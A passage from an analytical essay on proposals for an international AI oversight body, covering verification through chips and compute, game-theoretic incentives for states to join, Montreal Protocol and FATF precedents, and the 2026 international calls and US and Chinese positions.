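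Intelligence can also mislead. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American government claimed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors in the country found no evidence of this, and the claim turned out to be false. A tip should lead to an inspection, which either side can use to show that the tip was wrong.

States can use several other methods without anyone's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists heat signatures, power consumption, customs records and large financial transactions among them. These can reveal large undeclared data centres, but not whether a centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

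An AI body could therefore begin with declared data centres, a register of new chips and a protected channel for whistleblowers. It could check that a state had listed its largest sites, but for some years it would have to rely on the developer or the national authority for much of its information about what happened inside them. The IAEA also relies on states' own accounts, but it then tests them independently. Euratom, a regional authority, does part of this work for EU member states, and the EU's AI Office might play a similar role.

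### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Critics objected to the comparison as soon as it became popular. In 2023 Chatham House, a British think tank, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published articles arguing that the IAEA was a poor precedent. Inspectors can find and weigh uranium, whereas an AI model is software that people can copy and send abroad in minutes. The line between permitted and forbidden use is also clearer for nuclear material. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to about 5%, while weapons usually need around 90%. With AI, a hospital and an attacker may use the same model.

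The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin made a similar case in October 2026. He told the news site Lenta.ru that those calling for a comprehensive ban had no answer on verification, which he thought "practically impossible" for technical reasons (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)). He said that states keep their most advanced systems secret, and that the technology has many users, spreads quickly and can be built into many other products.

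Those who favour an agency reply that inspectors can count hardware instead of software. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months for a decade, and that development on this scale is detectable. The two 2025 studies build on the same fact. They contradict Kozyulin's "impossible", at least for training in large data centres. However, nobody has yet tried their full schemes between rival states.

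Counting chips only partly answers the objection. It can reveal that a state is training a large model, and the body can then ask whether the state declared and tested it. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether the model was civilian or military, because the duty to declare and test would apply to both. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a chip register offers little help once someone has published or stolen the model. Nuclear safeguards don't face this problem, because plutonium can't be copied as a model can.

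Baker and colleagues also acknowledge that states could verify a compute limit or a test score perfectly even if they had chosen the wrong limit. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, knows that 8 kg of missing plutonium is dangerous.

Accascina, a former UN official, argued in July 2026 that the political obstacles needn't be permanent. In 1953 nuclear technology was also concentrated in two rival powers, and four years later they had an agency, because both had decided it was better to see what the other was doing. He proposed starting with a small UN unit. Developers would extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they already have with the British and American institutes.

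His history is somewhat generous. In 1957 the agency had few inspectors and weak rules, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it mainly as a check on other countries, without opening their own weapons programmes. They accepted each other's inspectors only thirty years later, when they agreed to limit weapons that both could count.

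## Getting states to join and to comply

Rival powers accept inspections when they expect to gain from the agreement that requires them. A state may expect to gain more by staying out of an AI agreement, because it would benefit from other countries' caution while its own developers continue at full speed.

### Why a state might stay out

Two imaginary states, A and B, can each join the proposed body and apply its measures, or stay out. Each state that joins makes a catastrophe less likely. This is worth 4 points to each state, because an AI system that escapes in one country can do damage in the other. A state that joins also loses 6 points, mostly because its developers have to work more slowly. In each cell of the table, A's result comes first.

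| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 2, 2 | −2, 4 |
| A stays out | 4, −2 | 0, 0 |

If both join, each gets 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, which is better than the 0 each gets if neither does. But B does better by staying out, whatever A does. It gets 4 instead of 2 if A joins, and 0 instead of −2 if A doesn't. A is in the same position, so neither joins. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

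Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, which costs the outsider 3 and the member 1.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A joins | 2, 2 | −3, 1 |
| A stays out | 1, −3 | 0, 0 |

B now prefers to join if A does (2 instead of 1), but if A stays out, B is better off outside too. Each state therefore needs some confidence in the other. If B thinks A will join with probability *p*, joining is the better choice when:

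2p − 3(1 − p) > p, so p > 0.75

In a treaty between two states, drafters can remove the risk of ratifying first with a clause that delays the duties and penalties until both have ratified. The clause works even without a penalty, because neither state can stay out and still benefit from the other's restraint. If a treaty among 190 states could not start until all of them had ratified, each would have a veto. Drafters therefore usually let a treaty take effect with fewer members, and then they need a way to deal with the states that have not joined.

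A benefit reserved for members works differently. Suppose that, in the first table, membership also brings help with testing and security worth 3. If A joins, B gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out. If A doesn't, B gets 1 by joining and 0 by staying out. Joining is better either way, so B doesn't have to guess what A will do, but somebody has to pay for the benefit.

Penalties are weaker against a great power. If B's economy is so large that a break in trade lowers B's payoff by only 1 and A's by 3, B gets 3 by staying out and 2 by joining, so it stays out. A would get −5 if it joined and imposed the penalty, so it has good reason to do neither.

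After a state joins, its compliance depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it cheating. If the other member complies, a state gets a benefit of 4 by secretly ignoring the rules, compared with 2 by complying. If it would lose 3 when caught, complying is the better choice only when inspectors catch more than two-thirds of cheating. The weak verification methods of the next few years may not reach that rate.

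These numbers are invented, and real governments disagree about the actual values. A government that valued its own restraint at 7 would adopt the measures without any treaty. A government that valued each state's restraint at only 2 would lose even if both joined (2 + 2 − 6 = −2). Much of the dispute between the United States and the supporters of an international body is about how much restraint is worth, and penalties don't resolve that disagreement.

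### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and aerosol cans that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty was to take effect once it had been ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption. Members then had a year to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them either. They later banned imports from non-members of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the treaty's limits were exempt from these restrictions.

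Only 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol at first, but by September 2009 every UN member had joined. Analysts often credit the trade limits for South Korea's decision to join in 1992, because it exported many of the products they covered. China and India had held back over the cost. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra expenses, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade limits and the fund arrived at nearly the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed.

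It also helped that chemical companies were developing substitutes and that American officials had estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country did so. The United States, the largest economy, therefore wanted the treaty and helped to impose its penalties. The proposed AI body would have to start despite US opposition.

The members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. Trager and colleagues' plan to ban goods made with uncertified AI would face the same problem, probably to a greater degree.

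Compliance had one serious lapse. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for about five years when they should have been falling. Air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. China stepped up its inspections, and emissions fell again within a few years, without trade penalties. This is one of the more encouraging cases of a great power correcting itself. But it depended on instruments in neighbouring countries that could detect the gas, and an undeclared training run leaves much less for neighbours to measure.

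### Lists that banks act on

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has got countries to change their laws without a treaty. The G7 countries founded it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about 40 members. It writes standards, organises reviews of almost every country's rules and publishes two lists of countries with weaknesses. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates. The FATF asks governments to order extra checks or stronger measures for countries on the "black list", which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

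Banks do much of the enforcement. They ask more questions about payments from a listed country, or stop handling them, because their own regulators can fine them for moving criminals' money. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average. Listed countries often have other economic troubles, so the effect is hard to isolate, but the reforms that followed listing also suggest that it puts pressure on governments. The FATF put 23 countries and territories on its first list in 2000 and 2001, and all of them had done enough to get off it by October 2006. Pakistan, grey-listed in 2018, completed 34 required reforms before it left the list in 2022.

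Powerful countries have had an easier time. In 2016 reviewers gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on finding out who really owns a company, but the FATF didn't list the country. Congress passed a law to fix the problem in 2021, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, yet its members rejected Ukraine's requests that year to blacklist Russia.

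An AI body could publish a list like the FATF's, naming states that have no register or whose authority can't examine a model. It would also need companies to act on the list, as banks do with the FATF's. The most likely candidates are cloud companies, insurers and large business customers. But banks act on the FATF's list because national law requires them to, and a cloud company would need a similar legal reason to turn down a paying customer from a listed country.

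### Market access and chips

In November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, backed denying market access, the one penalty that the Venice signatories had named. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris declaration on AI before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, wanted every country to shut out companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI.

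The European Union has used its market this way before. It lets companies send Europeans' personal data freely to a country only if that country protects the data about as well as the EU does. Japan adopted extra rules for European data and qualified in 2019. South Korea strengthened its data-protection authority in 2020 and qualified in 2021. The EU already has the legal means to use its market this way for AI, since the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model or order it withdrawn from the European market.

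Using that power against American companies could bring retaliation. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada has since signed both the September call for an AI body and the Paris declaration, but barring an American model would be riskier.

A buyer's threat to leave is also weaker when it obviously wants the product. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline on 12 June. AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that Macron strongly urged the United States at that month's G7 summit not to keep such models to itself. Five months later he proposed making market access conditional. The two positions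 are compatible, but an American negotiator would remember the plea. Macron also warned that American firms would lose value if access could disappear at any moment, and promised more money for France's own AI industry. Customers will spend more on alternatives to American models if Washington cuts them off more often.

Market access also gives other countries little hold over a model that its developer uses only internally.

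Access to chips gives more leverage over most states, because nobody can train a frontier model without them. The clearest case is the United Arab Emirates, where G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment, partly to keep its access to American chips. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances on security. An international body could similarly ask for a register and regular audits in return for access to chips.

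China reacted differently when the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to it in October 2022. It paid to expand its own chip industry and restricted exports of metals that foreign chipmakers need. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to stay within the American limits. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip, the H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue. But the United States never offered China chips in exchange for safety measures, so the episode is poor evidence of how China would respond to such an offer.

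Other countries also have some leverage over the United States. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of the leading American chip designs. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory demand that the United States join an international body, but Taiwan depends on it for defence and ASML needs American parts.

### Benefits for members

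Poorer countries have the most to gain from shared evaluations. Low-income countries have six teams that respond to computer-security incidents, compared with 500 in high-income countries, according to figures the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, cited in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that the UN supports a network of 27 centres that train people in AI and that Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for such work. If the proposed body ran the fund, it could pay for national evaluators and give its members' security teams early access to models that find software flaws.

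In the payoff example, the benefit gave states a reason to join because outsiders couldn't have it. Much of what an AI body would produce would also benefit non-members. The signatories of the Paris declaration plan to put test results in a public repository, which should make AI safer but gives states no reason to join. A warning about an escaped agent should go to everyone, because the agent could attack from a non-member's servers as easily as from a member's. Training, computing time and help with investigations are easier to reserve for members.

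These benefits would do little to attract the United States or China, which can test models themselves. But each lacks reliable knowledge of the other's most dangerous systems. An exchange of test results might appeal to both, provided the methods protected their secrets.

### The calls of autumn 2026

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president started the call for an international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring governments together when models pass certain levels of capability. The Finnish president published the text on 21 September 2026. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), although the text does not mention inspectors.

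Reports differ on how many countries signed. The original list has 22 names, but two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission, so leaders or ministers from 20 countries signed at the start. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day, and Aguirre counted 22. France, the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India weren't on the original list. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, as Gill told reporters.

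Macron announced his own declaration on 9 November, after a meeting of about 50 people held in Paris and by video. The first to sign were six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but his government didn't sign. Two weeks later Macron put the total at 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders.

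The table compares the two texts with the measures from Venice. The Paris entries combine the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the fuller list of commitments in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

| Measure | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Absent | Absent from the listed commitments |
| Disclosure | Companies publish their safety protocols and admit independent evaluators | Developers publish known risks and admit independent evaluators; non-sensitive test results go into a public repository |
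| Tripwires | States meet when a model crosses a threshold that nobody has yet set | Developers build ways to shut models down, with no shared limit that triggers their use |
| Incident reports | Governments share reports of serious incidents | Signatories strengthen early warning and reporting, and governments open protected channels for whistleblowers |
| International body | UN members explore one | Signatories study a mechanism for cooperation |

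Registration, the easiest of the three measures to agree on, is no longer included. This may be an oversight, since incident reports and thresholds both work better if officials know which models exist. The Paris signatories add a promise, which the Venice scientists didn't propose, that governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Libnanews (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The September call has the same weakness. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency or binding rule.

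At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres asked states to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management, backed by independent and credible oversight" within a year, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Gill said the framework would help countries build their own safety institutions and would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. The summit did not cover military AI and was not meant to negotiate anything. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will decide whether to keep the deadline. The next session of the Global Dialogue, the UN's forum on AI, is due in New York in May 2027.

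### The United States, China and the companies

The American government has objected to international control in principle. Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His officials had already opposed the UN's scientific panel on AI, which only writes reports, as an overreach of the UN's mandate. In February they forced a vote on appointing the panel's members and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American representative argued that the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

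The strongest American argument is about competition. Three-quarters of the world's large-scale AI computing is in the United States, so common limits would restrain American companies most, and nobody can yet verify China's compliance to a rival's satisfaction. The argument about sovereignty is harder to apply to the Venice body, because Washington would keep the power to stop a model.

At home, the administration relies on a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with Trump on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but no court can enforce the promises. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the accord as mainly self-regulation. An international body could still use the accord by offering to recognise the auditors' reports if they met a common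 standard.

The order against Anthropic's models shows that the administration will intervene when it sees a security risk, so an agreement on dangerous capabilities might interest Washington more than one on AI in general. Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but called their response "strictly nationalist".

China has been much friendlier to international institutions, though it did not sign the September call or the Paris declaration. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to share technology and help developing countries, and said much less about checking what states do. China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee updated in September 2025. The framework lists loss of human control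 as a risk, but it is guidance and not law. China risks little by supporting a body while the United States is certain to refuse, so China's position will become clear only when someone asks it to accept inspections.

Senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Axios reported that the American side called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"; China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel is a small step, but it is the only part of the Venice package that both powers have accepted between themselves.

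The leading companies have asked for more international cooperation than their government will support. At the G7 summit in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set testing standards and analyze risks impartially. In September he asked the UN Security Council for fast systems to report and classify incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same meeting that states could start with narrow agreements every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and build systems to evaluate models and verify compliance. One set of tests would also cost these companies less than a different set in every country. Neither man's proposals, as reported, would let an international body stop a model. The heads of Nvidia and Meta oppose any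 slowdown.

Some opponents want tougher rules and see an international body as a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says that negotiating a global agreement takes years, during which companies can carry on as before. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under existing laws, including those against hacking, and that the threat of prison or fines in the billions would soon end reckless behaviour. He is right that enforcement at home needn't wait for a treaty. But it wouldn't help a country like Australia if a foreign developer's AI agent broke into its systems and that developer's government declined to act.

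### Which states should start

**All states at once.** A body founded by every UN member would have the widest authority, and poorer countries would help write its rules. In *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*, Guterres promised every country a seat at the table. The dialogue's first session, in July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives from 170 countries, according to *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026). But agreement among so many states is slow. Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1980 to 1992, and it took effect only in 1997. A majority can also outvote the United States, as it did over the scientific panel, but this gives it no power over American models.

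The president of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, told reporters in Geneva that countries need not wait for a structure that all 193 members accept. A coalition of willing states could agree on a registration form, exchange incident reports and audit one another's authorities within a year or two. Britain might help, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to advance international standards. But even friendly governments will want room to differ. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

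The coalition's weakness is that it would contain few frontier developers. Without the United States and China, its members would have about a tenth of the world's large-scale AI computing. They could regulate the leading models only as customers and would face the retaliation described above.

**The United States and China could agree first.** An agreement between them could cover most frontier training, and neither would have to worry that the other was gaining an advantage by staying out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts in 1967 before other states joined. However, France and China stayed out of that treaty until 1992, and its rules favoured the states that already had nuclear weapons. If the United States and China wrote the AI rules alone, they might likewise exempt their own armed forces and restrict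 everyone else. They haven't yet agreed on anything beyond talking and reporting incidents.

States can follow more than one of these routes at the same time. The two powers could make their incident channel work while a coalition builds the institution and leaves room for them to join. The coalition would need to choose carefully when its penalties begin. If it adapted the Montreal rule and waited until its members held two-thirds of the world's computing power, the United States alone could block the penalties by not joining. A threshold based on members' share of world spending on AI services would be closer to the Montreal rule, which counted consumption, and customer states might reach it without the United States.
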